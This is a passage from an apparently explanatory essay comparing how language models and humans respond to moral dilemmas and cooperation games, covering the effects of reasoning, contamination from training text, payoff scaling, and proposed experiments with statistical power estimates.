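The team also gave the models scenarios like those used for the CNI model. Earlier research had found that human groups become more utilitarian because they are more sensitive to consequences. The models' averages showed some sign of this, but individual models differed. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large. Llama 3.3 became more accepting of harmful acts that produced better outcomes, but greater sensitivity to consequences can't explain why it also became more accepting of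 some options that produced worse ones.

### Why a match may not mean a shared mechanism

The group study suggests that people and models can change their answers in the same direction for different reasons. Models also learn from human writing, which includes philosophers' arguments about Footbridge, textbook accounts of dual-process theory and the experiments that researchers now repeat on them. A model could reproduce a published finding because it has learned what such studies report. To reduce this risk, Li and Shirado did not tell their models that one of their games would be repeated, in case the models had learned that cooperation is the best strategy in repeated games.

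Li and Shirado's main result resembles the 2012 paper's claim more than it resembles human behaviour, since the replication in 21 laboratories found almost no effect. The fall from 96% to 20% is far larger than anything psychologists have found in human players. Li and Shirado note that models need not follow human patterns of thought. They suggest that training models to be helpful favours giving, and that reasoning techniques favour selfish play because they descend partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This is speculation, but it would explain the result without any human-like intuition.

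Copying from text evidently isn't the whole explanation for how models play, either. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the units of the payoffs shifted a model's cooperation by up to 64 percentage points, and that five models often moved in opposite directions. People respond only modestly, even to large changes in real money. The models may still have learned a distorted version of this human pattern from text.

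### A test that could separate the predictions

De Melo and colleagues recommend testing one model, with its weights fixed, at several levels of reasoning. Researchers should measure how much the model writes at each level and check that more reasoning improves its answers to problems with known solutions. They should run the condition without reasoning twice to find out how many verdicts change by chance. In another condition, the model should write irrelevant text of the same length as its reasoning, to test whether length alone affects its verdicts.

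The scenarios should be new and unpublished, each in the four versions that the CNI model requires, and only some should involve physical force. The corrective model predicts that reasoning will increase approval of beneficial sacrifices, most of all when they require force. If reasoning affects language models as thinking about reasons affected Ng and colleagues' participants, it will mainly change the models' sensitivity to norms. The hybrid model predicts that answers a language model gives nearly every time will stay the same, while those it gives about half the time will become more or less frequent. To tell these answers apart, researchers would have to ask each question perhaps 50 times, not three.

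Researchers could test the social heuristics hypothesis by giving a model one-off and repeated versions of the same game, told through an unfamiliar story. They could also describe the same outcome in two ways and see whether reasoning narrows the gap between its answers.

Asking the same questions more often can't make up for having too few scenarios. If the effect of reasoning has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across scenarios, researchers would need about 200 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of four points, roughly the size of the larger human estimate. With Madur's 15 trolley problems, they could reliably detect only an average shift of about 14 points or more.

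Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its verdict by replacing that reasoning with an equally long argument for the opposite conclusion, then letting the model answer. This test is impossible with people. If the verdict is the same after either argument, it did not depend on the reasoning.
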